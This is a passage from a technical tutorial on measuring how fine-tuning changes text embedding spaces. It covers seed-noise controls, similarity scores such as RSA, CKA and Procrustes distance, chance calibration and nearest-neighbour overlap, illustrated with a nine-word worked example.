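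average of |F₁ − G|² = |s|² + r²

average of |F₁ − F₂|² = 2r²

If the first average is 0.50 and the second is 0.20, then r² is 0.10 and |s|² is 0.40, so 80% of the squared movement is systematic. Neighbour overlaps can't be subtracted like this, but they can still be compared. If texts keep 40% of their neighbours after fine-tuning, and two fine-tuned runs share only 45%, then changing the seed disturbs neighbourhoods almost as much as fine-tuning does.

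Even two runs with the same seed can differ, for instance because a graphics processor doesn't always add numbers in the same order. *LODESTAR* (2026), a paper on question answering, reports that repeating a run of its system with the same seed changed the average score by 0.0010. The standard deviation across three seeds, which set the order and grouping of the training questions, was 0.0054.

The control runs should vary both the order of the texts and the starting weights. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites an earlier finding that the two contribute about equally to differences in accuracy between fine-tuning runs. In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020), the order of the texts affected the predictions of simple sentiment classifiers about as much as a change in the data used to train the word vectors, and the starting weights often had less effect.

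The general model also depends on the random seed used to train it. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses 100 BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. Someone who downloads a single general model can vary only the fine-tuning seed, so the noise level they measure applies only to that model.

For the run without labels, a model like BERT can keep predicting missing words in the task's texts, so it adapts to their vocabulary and style without learning the task. *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (2019) used a related control. It fine-tuned BERT eight times on each of several tasks, for 250 steps per run, and also continued BERT's original training four times on text from books. Because the books weren't the texts of the tasks, this control shows the effect of further training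 in general. Isolating the effect of the domain requires training on the task's own texts, preferably with the same number of steps and learning rate as the fine-tuning.

Shuffling the labels keeps the texts, the loss function and the frequency of each label, but breaks the link between texts and labels. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) describes BERT models trained to recognise which of three relations holds between two concepts. With true labels, the concept pairs clustered by relation. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed near chance (one third), and a two-dimensional map of the embeddings showed no clusters. So the clusters depended on training with the true labels.

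But training on shuffled labels can change a model more than training on true labels, so the change it produces is not a minimum for all training. In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022), image networks changed more when more of their labels were random. These networks had already learned the same classes from similar images, so the true labels required little change, while fitting random labels meant undoing that learning. The update formula suggests that random labels also cause more change because the errors y − p stay large until the model has memorised individual texts. A shuffled run is therefore most useful for checking whether a particular pattern, such as two separate clusters, appears without a real task.

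The result may also depend on the measure. *ReSi* (2024) tests whether similarity measures can tell apart models trained with different amounts of label shuffling. Nearest-neighbour overlap scored a perfect 1.00 for SmolLM2, but only 0.35 to 0.84 for BERT and its smaller relative ALBERT.

### How much neighbours vary between runs

Most published figures on unstable neighbours concern word vectors trained from scratch. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) credits Hellrich and Hahn with first showing that a word's neighbours can change substantially when only the random seed differs. It adds that increasing the vector size often stops helping at around 300 dimensions.

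In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*. On average, any two runs shared only four of the ten nearest neighbours of "international". All three lists included "metropolitan" and "national", but only one included "glimmerglass", the name of an opera festival.

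Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, trained more than 10,000 models on Wikipedia in seven languages. In two word2vec runs on English Wikipedia, "momentum" kept eight of its ten nearest neighbours. One of the two that dropped out, "angular", fell only from ninth to eleventh place, and its cosine similarity with "momentum" went from 0.576 to 0.570. So a word can lose neighbours without moving much, because many other words are about equally close.

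The number of neighbours also affects which words seem stable. Rettenmeier ranked 1,000 words by the overlap of their two nearest neighbours and again by the overlap of their 50 nearest. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.65 for word2vec, 0.42 for GloVe and 0.29 for fastText, a method that builds word vectors from pieces of words.

According to Rettenmeier, two training runs are usually enough to estimate the noise level of a whole space, because the estimate averages over so many words. The ten neighbours of a single word are a much smaller sample, so it's worth doing more runs to judge individual words. Five runs give ten pairs to compare.

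Researchers disagree about whether rare words are less stable. In Wendlandt and colleagues' runs on a small collection of newspaper text, rare words were less stable than frequent ones, and the stability of medium-frequency words varied widely. But in a larger analysis that also considered part of speech, training text and algorithm, they could predict a word's stability just as well without its frequency. *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings* (2019) objects that many of these other factors are related to frequency.

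Rettenmeier's experiments may explain part of the disagreement. A word's instability hardly depended on its frequency when only the seed and document order changed. But rare words were less stable in word2vec and GloVe, though not in fastText, when each run used a different random sample of the documents. Rettenmeier measured changes in a word's similarity to thousands of others, so the ten nearest neighbours of rare words may still show a different pattern. It is safer to compare a word with words of similar frequency, and best to compare it with itself in the other runs.

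By part of speech, Wendlandt and colleagues found average overlaps of 47% for numerals, 30% for nouns, 25% for prepositions and similar words, and 22% for punctuation marks. These averages include pairs of spaces with different training texts or algorithms, so they don't measure noise from the seed alone. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found nearly the reverse order when they compared newer models' next-token predictions. Predictions from models with different seeds were most similar for frequent tokens and function words such as prepositions, and least similar for rare tokens and content words such as nouns. But two models can predict "of" in the same contexts and still give it different neighbours.

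Fine-tuned encoders should vary less than word vectors trained from scratch, because all the runs start from the same weights. Their average scores often look stable. In *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025), three extra fine-tuning runs of an embedding model for African languages all averaged between 63.5 and 63.6 over 12 tasks. Runs with similar averages can still differ on individual texts. Du and Nguyen fine-tuned a large BERT model with ten seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 71.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, yet pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 13.8% of the test items. *PolyPythias* (2025) finds that token vectors remain similar across seeds in fifty language models trained from scratch. None of these studies reports how many neighbours two fine-tuned encoders share, so anyone who wants that figure for their own model has to measure it.

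Failed runs can make the noise level look too low. When Du and Nguyen raised the learning rate, between 9 and 13 of every 20 runs did no better than always guessing the most common label. The vectors of these failed runs differed less from one another than those of successful runs, probably because training had barely changed the weights. Checking the accuracy of every run before using it to estimate noise is therefore important. Runs can also vary too much, which is why Zhou and Srikumar left the large version of BERT out of their study.

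Instability can also affect which words seem to have changed most. Wendlandt and colleagues initialised a part-of-speech tagger with their word vectors and let training adjust the vectors. The words whose neighbours had varied most between the original runs generally moved furthest. A list of the words that moved furthest may therefore include many that were already unstable before fine-tuning.

### What to write down first

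Most of the people Boggust and colleagues interviewed compare embedding spaces by picking items and looking at their neighbours. Many worried that they picked items unsystematically, and some worried that other researchers would see the results as cherry-picked. One had stopped using t-SNE, a popular method for drawing two-dimensional maps of embeddings, because "you can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE." Another raised a similar concern about rotating one space to fit the other.

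Chance alone produces plenty to pick from. In a comparison set of 5,000 words, about 50 will fall in the most extreme 1% of the noise even if training had no systematic effect. It's easy to invent an explanation for some of them afterwards. To prevent this, a researcher can write down the following before looking at any results:

- how to choose the texts, and the seed for any random sampling
- the layer, pooling, prefix and scaling
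- the main measure, and the number of neighbours k if it uses them
- the number of runs of each kind, and the accuracy below which a run counts as failed
- the expected changes, and what would count against them

An expectation should be specific enough that the results could prove it wrong. "Training will separate positive from negative words" is too vague, because the words can be chosen later. A better version is that "good" and "bad" will no longer be among each other's ten nearest neighbours in any of five fine-tuned runs, but still will be in all five runs with shuffled labels.

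Unexpected changes are often the most interesting, but researchers can't list them in advance. One solution is to split the comparison set at random and search one half freely, without looking at the other. Researchers then write down any pattern they find as a prediction and check it in the second half. A single word can't be in both halves, so they can instead repeat the fine-tuning with other seeds to see whether the word changes in the same way. This doesn't show what in the training data caused the change.

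## Scoring the similarity of the two spaces as wholes

Once both models have encoded the comparison set, the shortest summary of the change is a single score for how similar the two spaces are. Researchers have proposed dozens of these scores. Three of the best known are representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment and Procrustes distance.

### Three formulas

X is the table of vectors from the general model, with one row per item, and Y is the table from the fine-tuned model, with the same items in the same order.

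Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It compares the distances among the items. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in the general model and d′ᵢⱼ is their distance in the fine-tuned one, RSA is the correlation between the two lists of distances:

RSA = Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̄)(d′ᵢⱼ − d̄′) / √( Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̄)² × Σ (d′ᵢⱼ − d̄′)² )

The sums run over all pairs of items, and d̄ and d̄′ are the average distances. Many studies of text use cosine similarities instead of distances.

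Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting the average vector from every row of each table. For these centred tables,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of XᵀY is the dot product of one column of X with one column of Y. An equivalent recipe is to build, for each model, a table with the dot product of every pair of items. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, read as long lists of numbers. It is 1 when they match up to a constant factor, and it can't fall below 0.

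Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating one space to fit the other as closely as possible:

d² = minimum over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2S

Q can be any rotation or reflection, and S is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Researchers usually centre both tables first, and often also divide X by ‖X‖ and Y by ‖Y‖. After both steps, d ranges from 0 for identical shapes to √2 (about 1.41).

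### Changes that leave the scores the same

Some changes to a space have no effect on these scores:

| Change to one of the spaces | RSA with cosines | RSA with straight-line distances | Linear CKA | Procrustes, centred and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting it | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying all vectors by one positive number | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Adding one vector to all vectors | Can change | Same | Same | Same |
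| Scaling each vector to length 1 | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Stretching it in one direction | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Models trained separately have unrelated coordinates, so a score for comparing them has to be unaffected by rotation. A fine-tuned copy may have kept roughly the same coordinates as the original, and Procrustes alignment can check this. If the best rotation barely reduces ‖X − Y‖², the coordinates are still comparable, and subtracting the two models' vectors for the same input gives a meaningful displacement. If the rotation reduces the difference a lot, much of the apparent movement was rotation.

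Adding the same vector to every embedding leaves CKA at exactly 1, but it can change every search result. In the toy model with "great" at (4, 3) and "terrible" at (3, 4), subtracting (3.5, 3.5) from all vectors changes the cosine of the two words from 0.96 to −1. Fine-tuning can cause such a shift, as it did in the narrowly trained language models, whose vectors for ordinary web texts all moved slightly towards the training topic. CKA centres the embeddings, which removes the shift, so it's worth also reporting the distance between the two models' average vectors.

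### The nine words again

In the nine-word example, training moved "good" and "nice" up by 1.5, moved "bad", "awful" and "generous" down by 1.5, and left the other four words in place. Let u be the column of first numbers, which training didn't change, v the second numbers before training, and v′ the second numbers after it. The column averages are 1.989, 0.2 and 0.033. After subtracting them, the dot products of the columns are:

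| Columns | Dot product |
|---|---|
| u · u | 19.07 |
| v · v | 1.26 |
| u · v | 0.11 |
| v′ · v′ | 14.06 |
| u · v′ | −1.41 |
| v · v′ | 2.16 |

XᵀY has the entries u · u, u · v′, v · u and v · v′. With unrounded values, the three parts of the formula are

‖XᵀY‖² = 363.62 + 1.98 + 0.01 + 4.67 = 370.28

‖XᵀX‖ = √(363.62 + 2 × 0.01 + 1.59) = 19.11

‖YᵀY‖ = √(363.62 + 2 × 1.98 + 197.68) = 23.78

so CKA = 370.28 / (19.11 × 23.78) ≈ 0.81.

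That looks like a modest change, even though "good" and "bad" have moved far apart and "generous" now lies among the insults. It looks modest because the term 363.62 makes up 98% of the numerator. This term comes from the first column, where six words that express a judgement lie near 3 and three topic words lie near 0, a gap that training did not change.

The other two scores behave in a similar way. This table gives all three, with straight-line distances for RSA and the centred and scaled version of Procrustes distance:

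| Items | RSA | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine words | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| The six judgement words | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.96 |

If "film", "director" and "actor" are left out, almost nothing remains of the old arrangement of the other six words. Rotation explains almost none of the change, since the best rotation, of about four degrees, lowers the squared difference between the centred tables for all nine words only from 11.0 to 10.9.

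Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write CKA in a form that shows why wide gaps dominate. Let λᵢ be the amount of variation along the i-th main direction of one space and μₐ the amount along the a-th main direction of the other. Then

CKA = Σᵢ Σₐ λᵢ μₐ Mᵢₐ / ( √Σλᵢ² × √Σμₐ² )

where Mᵢₐ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the items' positions along the two directions agree. If two directions both survive training unchanged, and one has ten times the variation of the other in both models, it adds 100 times as much to the score. RSA is closely related, and Kang and colleagues note that it becomes equivalent to CKA with an extra centring step.

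In a real comparison set, the widest gap may be between languages, topics or sources. Mixing film reviews with encyclopedia articles could therefore produce a high CKA even if the reviews have moved a lot relative to one another. This is another reason to score task texts and general texts separately.

### Which layers change

Researchers can also score each layer of a transformer separately to see where the representations changed. Merchant and colleagues did this for BERT in 2020, using RSA. They took 5,000 tokens, which form about 12.5 million pairs, computed the cosine similarity of each pair in the pretrained and fine-tuned models, and correlated the two sets of similarities. Because the pretraining seed might affect the results, they pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on each task, and averaged the results.

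On Wikipedia sentences, the layers near the input hardly changed for any task. The layers above them did, to different depths:

- After training to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer.
- After training to find answers in a passage, the model resembled the original up to layer 7 and then departed from it steeply.
- After training on parsing, the change began at layers 4 and 5.

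They suggest that gradients weaken on their way down from the loss, so the layers closest to it change most.

A low score in a layer doesn't prove that the task required the change, so the researchers also froze the lower layers during training and measured accuracy. Accuracy on sentence pairs held up until they froze the last two layers as well. Accuracy on finding answers dropped once three or fewer layers could change. Parsing accuracy was the first to drop as more layers were frozen. The RSA curves show the same order for the three tasks. The researchers also tried removing the upper layers. Three layers were enough to come close to full accuracy on sentence pairs, and five were enough for finding answers.

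In most studies of newer models, training for a task changes the upper layers. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment, question answering and translation, and the later layers changed most in every case (*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*). In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), fine-tuning a robot-control model reshaped the final third of its layers. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) examined individual features and found that the early layers kept general linguistic ones.

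The amount of change still depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) uses CKA to compare models before and after fine-tuning, varying how much of the model can change during training. When more could change, the upper layers moved further from the original on SST-2, the film-review data that Kim used, but stayed close to it on two paraphrase datasets.

Mohr and colleagues measured how well each layer's vectors work for retrieval in current sentence encoders. Even before fine-tuning, the last layer worked far better than the middle ones. Fine-tuning widened the gap, and the earlier layers got worse. So comparing last-layer vectors covers the part of a sentence encoder where most of the usable information lies.

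Li and colleagues also estimated which connections inside each fine-tuned model matter for its task. They hid informative words, such as those that express sentiment, and calculated how strongly each connection passed the effect on to the output. The most important layers were often not the ones that had changed most. This is compatible with the freezing results, because a layer can do essential work without changing if it already did that work in the general model.

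Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, show that much of a layer's apparent change can be noise. They trained ModernBERT encoders further on biomedical text, without task labels. One version learned throughout by predicting masked words. The other spent most of its training predicting the next word and then returned to masked words. For their French base model, the two versions differed by 0.565 on a scale of 1 − CKA, compared with 0.497 between two masked-word runs with different seeds.

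They therefore divided each layer's difference by the difference between seeds. The ratio was close to 1 in the middle and upper layers, so the large differences there were mostly noise. In layers 0 to 7 it was between 5 and 44. The next-word version averaged 61.6 over eight medical tasks, against 58.9 for the masked-word version. Freezing the low layers during the next-word phase lowered the score to 59.3, while freezing the middle layers lowered it only to 61.2, which confirmed that the low layers mattered.

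This wasn't fine-tuning for a task, so it doesn't contradict the finding that task training mainly affects the upper layers. But the curves of Merchant and colleagues show the total change in each layer, noise included. A second fine-tuning run would allow the same division:

(1 − CKA of general and fine-tuned model) / (1 − CKA of two fine-tuned runs)

When similarity is scored layer by layer, the start marker's vector gives misleading scores at the input to the first layer. The vector is the same for every text at that point, so centring turns the whole table into zeros. This is why *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) reports near-zero CKA between the input and output of RoBERTa's first layer.

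### The score of two unrelated spaces

Even two unrelated spaces can have a CKA of 0.5 if the vectors have many dimensions and there are few texts. In both spaces, the centred vectors of any two texts are then nearly perpendicular, whatever the texts are about. Both tables of dot products therefore have large numbers on the diagonal, where each text is compared with itself, and small numbers elsewhere, so the cosine between the tables is high.

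*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) calculates the CKA score that two unrelated models get by chance. Suppose the models have d and d′ coordinates, each with variance 1 and uncorrelated with the others. The covariance between a coordinate from one model and a coordinate from the other should be zero, but when measured over n texts, its square averages 1/(n − 1) by chance. The squares of all d × d′ covariances therefore add up to about dd′/(n − 1). CKA divides this sum by the similarity of each space with itself, which gives a chance score of roughly d/n when n is much larger than d.

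Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance score. For linear CKA, the average over all possible ways of pairing the rows of one table with the rows of the other has an exact formula:

average CKA of shuffled pairings = √(D × D′) / (n − 1)

Here D, defined as (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², is roughly the number of directions over which the general model's vectors vary, and D′ is the same for the fine-tuned model. In the nine-word example, D is 1.13 and D′ is 1.94, so the average is 1.48/8, or 0.19. If D and D′ are both 100, the average is 0.5 with 201 texts and 0.02 with 5,001.

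An average doesn't show how high a score chance can produce. For that, Gröger and colleagues use a null distribution, the scores that result when there is no relationship. They keep X as it is, shuffle the rows of Y so that each text is paired with some other text's vector, and compute the score again. They repeat this 200 times, add the real score to the list, and take as the threshold τ the value that cuts off the top 5%. The calibrated score is

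(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the score is below τ. With a raw score of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.52, it comes to 0.28/0.48 = 0.58. Even one shuffle is informative. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* gives a CKA of 0.79 between two layers of a robot-control model and 0.02 after shuffling, so chance explains almost none of that score.

The procedure works for any score, including RSA and Procrustes distance, which are also inflated when vectors have many dimensions and there are few texts. It assumes that any text could equally well have been paired with any other, so if the comparison set contains several passages per document, the shuffling has to take that grouping into account.

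Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also inflates the score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and the best of 144 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying each shuffle to all layers at once and recording the best score each time. The threshold then applies to the best score, which researchers report.

Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that models of different kinds come to represent the world in the same way as they improve. Its supporters had found that better language models have spaces more similar to those of image models. Gröger and colleagues scored 204 pairs of language and image models on 1,024 captioned images. Some of the models had eight times as many dimensions as there were images. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language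 model's ability and its CKA with image models from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for scores that only compare which items are neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85.

They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on a common global shape. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixes up two things, because the neighbour scores are local and also disregard exact distances. They added a global score that disregards distances too. It connects all the items in each space by the shortest possible network of links and counts the links that both networks share. After calibration, this score also rose with the models' ability. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the agreement weakened both locally and globally. So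 the models agree on which items belong together much more than on how far apart they are.

These results concern models with separate origins. A general model and its fine-tuned copy share their starting weights, so they will nearly always score higher than a shuffled pairing, which shows very little. Calibration matters more when comparing scores across models, for example to test whether fine-tuning changed a model with 3,072 dimensions less than one with 768. Without it, the larger model may look more stable only because it has more dimensions. Using too few texts can also inflate scores. Touchent and de la Clergerie used 500 French texts with 768 numbers per vector, so chance similarity probably raised their CKA scores both between methods and between seeds.

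Encoding more texts is a better way around the problem than shortening the vectors. Kang and colleagues found that CKA underestimates the true similarity when researchers can record only some of the neurons in a brain. Keeping a small random selection of an embedding's dimensions would have the same effect.

### Do similar spaces go with similar predictions?

Even a well-calibrated score may be only weakly related to how similarly the models behave. The benchmark *ReSi* tests this for 24 measures. For each data set, it takes ten models that differ only in their training seeds, which makes 45 pairs. It checks whether pairs with more similar last-layer vectors also have more similar accuracies, and whether they give more similar class probabilities on each test item. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranks the pairs in the same order as the behavioral comparison does.

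The table shows the results for SST-2. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reports the figures for the combined score in the last row and for SmolLM2, a newer and larger language model.

| Measure | BERT, accuracy | BERT, probabilities | SmolLM2, accuracy | SmolLM2, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
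| Procrustes, centred and scaled | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Procrustes, centred only | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| CKA over several layers | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

For BERT, none of the three standard scores usefully predicts differences in accuracy. One likely reason is that accuracy varies little between seeds. The scores predict differences in probabilities better, but a correlation of 0.48 still leaves most of the ordering unexplained. The correlations are also uncertain because each model appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

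The SmolLM2 columns are closer to the case of fine-tuning a downloaded model, because all ten SmolLM2 models started from the same weights, while the BERT models started from checkpoints with different pretraining seeds. This may partly explain why the scores did better on accuracy for SmolLM2, though the two models differ in many other ways.

Khandait and Gerken's own score, in the last row, combines the dot-product tables of several layers before comparing two models. It is clearly better on the accuracy test. But layers from the whole model worked best on that test, while the deepest layers worked best on the probability test, so someone with a new model wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

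Small decisions in preparing the data can matter as much as the choice of measure. The two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether each table is divided by its overall size. In *ReSi*'s test with shuffled labels, where 1 is a perfect score, the version without scaling scored 0.86 for BERT on SST-2, while the version with scaling scored only 0.49. In this case the overall size of the vectors carried much of the information, and CKA, which ignores size, scored 0.59.

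Another of its tests concerns accidental associations. The researchers added a feature to the training data that predicted the label, reliably for some models and unreliably for others, and checked whether the measures could identify which models relied on it. For one image network, RSA, CKA and scaled Procrustes distance all scored a perfect 1.00. For BERT on SST-2, they scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.43. A high CKA between two sentiment models is therefore poor evidence that they rely on the same features of the text.

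Across all its tests, *ReSi* ranks CKA first among the 24 measures for language models, but eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. CKA is therefore a reasonable default for text embeddings, provided that small differences aren't given much weight.

### What one score can settle

An overall score is good for checking whether fine-tuning changed the space more than a different random seed would. It can also show which layers changed, or whether a lower learning rate kept the model closer to the original.

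The similarity score can't show whether a change was an improvement. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same data and measured how similar their internal spaces became. More similar networks did not always make fewer errors on new data. They used a neighbour-based measure because they consider CKA unsuitable for strongly curved spaces.

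A higher score also doesn't mean that fewer items moved the wrong way. Suppose the data in the nine-word example had contained no sarcastic reviews and "generous" had moved up by 1.5 with "good" and "nice", as it should in a sentiment model. The CKA between the two spaces would then have been 0.76 instead of 0.81. The mistake raises the score because moving "generous" down leaves the words less spread out along the second coordinate than moving it up would.

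## Measuring change around each word or text

CKA gave one number for all nine words, so it couldn't show that "generous" had moved in the wrong direction. Scoring each word separately can show this. The usual method is to compare an item's nearest neighbours in the general model with those in the fine-tuned one.

### From two neighbour lists to a score

1. Encode the N items of the comparison set with both models.
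2. Pick an item and find its k nearest neighbours in each space, leaving out the item itself.
3. Count the neighbours that are on both lists and turn the count into a score.
4. Repeat this for every item.
5. Look at the whole distribution of scores as well as the mean.

Two scores are common. If A is the set of neighbours in the general model and B the set in the fine-tuned one,

shared-neighbour fraction = |A ∩ B| / k

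Jaccard overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A text that keeps four of its ten neighbours after fine-tuning has a shared-neighbour fraction of 0.4. The two neighbour lists together contain 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 different texts, so the Jaccard overlap is 4/16 = 0.25.

If an item keeps a fraction s of its neighbours, its Jaccard overlap is s/(2 − s), so both scores rank items in the same order. But the average Jaccard overlap can't be calculated from the average fraction. If half the texts keep all their neighbours and the other half keep none, both averages are 0.5. If every text keeps half its neighbours, the average fraction is still 0.5 but the average Jaccard overlap is 0.33. It's therefore important to check which score a published figure uses, especially since the names vary. Gröger and colleagues call the average fraction "mutual k-nearest neighbours", and *Beyond Learning on Molecules by Weakly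 Supervising on Molecules* (2026) calls it "recall@5" for k = 5.

That paper compares pretrained models of molecules with versions fine-tuned on increasing amounts of data to predict toxicity. In ACE-Mol, molecules lost many of their original neighbours in the first fine-tuned version, and much less changed after that. In ChemBERTaV2, molecules lost their original neighbours gradually as the training data grew.

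Neighbour lists contain items rather than coordinates, so they can be compared without rotating one space to fit the other. The two models' vectors can even have different numbers of dimensions, which is one reason Boggust and colleagues based the Embedding Comparator on neighbours. The tool ranks items by the Jaccard overlap between their neighbour lists. When neighbours are chosen by cosine similarity, overlap can also detect a shift shared by all vectors, which CKA ignores.

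Finding all the neighbours among 100,000 texts means comparing about five billion pairs, but a random sample of items is enough to estimate the average. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026), which compares successive layers of a model, scores at most 500 items but searches the full set for their neighbours.

### What chance produces

The average shared-neighbour fraction of two unrelated spaces is k/(N − 1), because each neighbour in the first space has that probability of being among the k nearest in the second. With 1,001 texts, this chance level rises from 1% for k = 10 to 10% for k = 100. The chance level for Jaccard overlap is about half as large when k is small compared with N.

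Unlike the chance level of CKA, this one doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, as Gröger and colleagues prove. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, give a simple correction:

corrected fraction = (s − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the chance level. With k = 10 and 1,001 texts, a fraction of 0.40 becomes 0.394, so the correction hardly matters. It matters more in small sets.

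Scores for individual items are noisier than the average score. In two unrelated spaces with 1,001 texts, about one text in ten shares at least one of its ten nearest neighbours by chance. A score of 0.1, meaning one shared neighbour out of ten, may therefore be due to chance.

### The nine words with two neighbours each

This table lists the two nearest neighbours of each word in the invented example, closest first, by straight-line distance. Displacement is how far the word itself moved.

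| Word | Neighbours before | Neighbours after | Jaccard overlap | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | bad, nice | nice, superb | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| nice | good, generous | good, superb | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| bad | good, awful | awful, generous | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| awful | bad, good | bad, generous | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| generous | nice, good | bad, superb | 0 | 1.5 |
| superb | good, nice | generous, good | 1/3 | 0 |
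| film | actor, director | actor, director | 1 | 0 |
| director | film, actor | film, actor | 1 | 0 |
| actor | film, director | film, director | 1 | 0 |

For example, the nearest neighbors of "good" are "nice" and "bad" before fine-tuning, and "nice" and "superb" after. The two lists contain three distinct words and share only "nice", so their overlap is 1/3.

The mean overlap is (5 × 1/3 + 0 + 3 × 1)/9 ≈ 0.52, but no word has a score near 0.52. Three words kept both neighbours, five kept one of two, and "generous" kept none. The mean alone would wrongly suggest moderate change everywhere. Sorting the words by score makes it easy to find "generous", the one word that went wrong.

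The average shared-neighbour fraction is 0.61, compared with a chance level of 2/8 = 0.25. Nearly all of this difference comes from the gap between judgement words and topic words, the same gap that kept CKA high. The topic words lie far from the others and have only each other as close neighbours. Removing them doesn't change the neighbours of the six judgement words, whose average fraction is 0.42, close to the chance level of 2/5 = 0.40 among six words.

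### An item can change neighbours without moving

"Superb" didn't move, but "generous" replaced "nice" among its neighbours because those two words moved. Its neighbour overlap is the same as that of "good", which moved by 1.5.

Displacement has the opposite problem with "generous". Five words moved by exactly 1.5, so sorting the words by displacement wouldn't single it out. The sorted list would show only that training moved these five words and not the other four.

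Displacement shows which vectors training changed, which helps in tracing a change back to the training data. Neighbour overlap is closer to what a user notices because it shows whether an item's nearest neighbours changed. For instance, a search for texts similar to "superb" would now return "generous" first.

Displacement is also meaningful only if the two models' coordinates match. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) compares pairs of image networks trained from different random starting weights. The cosine between an image's two vectors did not correlate positively with the share of neighbours the image kept from one network to the other. This is expected, because separately trained networks have unrelated coordinates.

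### How many neighbours to count

The choice of k can change a word's score completely, even in the small example:

| Word | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| nice | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| bad | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| awful | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| generous | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |
| superb | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| film, director, actor | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With three neighbours, "nice" seems not to have changed at all, and "generous" ties with "bad" for the lowest score. With eight, every word would score 1, because each list would contain all the other words.

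A large k can also bring in neighbours that aren't close. The third neighbour of "film" is "generous", at a distance of 2.66 before training and 2.57 after, because the set contains no better candidate. Koepke and colleagues found the same problem in real data, a set of only 1,024 captioned images. Some nearest neighbours had nothing to do with the item, and two models could agree on them because the set had no better alternatives.

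Neighbour overlap depends on how large k is relative to the set. Koepke and colleagues compared a language model's vectors for captions with an image model's vectors for the pictures. The two models shared 13.5% of the ten nearest neighbours when the set had 1,024 items, but only 0.8% when it had 15 million. When k was fixed at 1% of the set, the overlap stayed stable. So both models grouped items into the same broad categories, such as cars, but differed in which cars they placed closest together.

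The size of the set matters in the dispute over whether models converge on local neighbourhoods. Gröger and colleagues counted ten neighbours among 1,024 items, and Koepke and colleagues object that this is about 1% of the set, so still coarse. When Koepke and colleagues compared two language models, or two image models, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 even in the large sets. A general model and its fine-tuned copy are more like these pairs, so their overlap probably falls less steeply as the set grows. Even so, a 40% overlap among 1,000 texts doesn't indicate the same amount of change as a 40% overlap among 100,000.

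The choice of k, the number of neighbours compared, can also affect which items stand out. Boggust and colleagues use 50 by default. When they compared word vectors from books of the 1900s and the 1990s, "les" stood out as stable at a small k because its closest neighbours were the same few French words in both periods. At a large k, the stable words included the names of days and months, which belong to large groups that had stayed together. In the chemistry study, the measured amount of change also depended on how many neighbours Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues counted.

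A sensible k matches how people will use the embeddings. If a search page shows ten results, k = 10 measures how much those results change. A second, larger k, such as 1% of the set, shows whether the lost neighbours stayed nearby.

### Details that affect the lists

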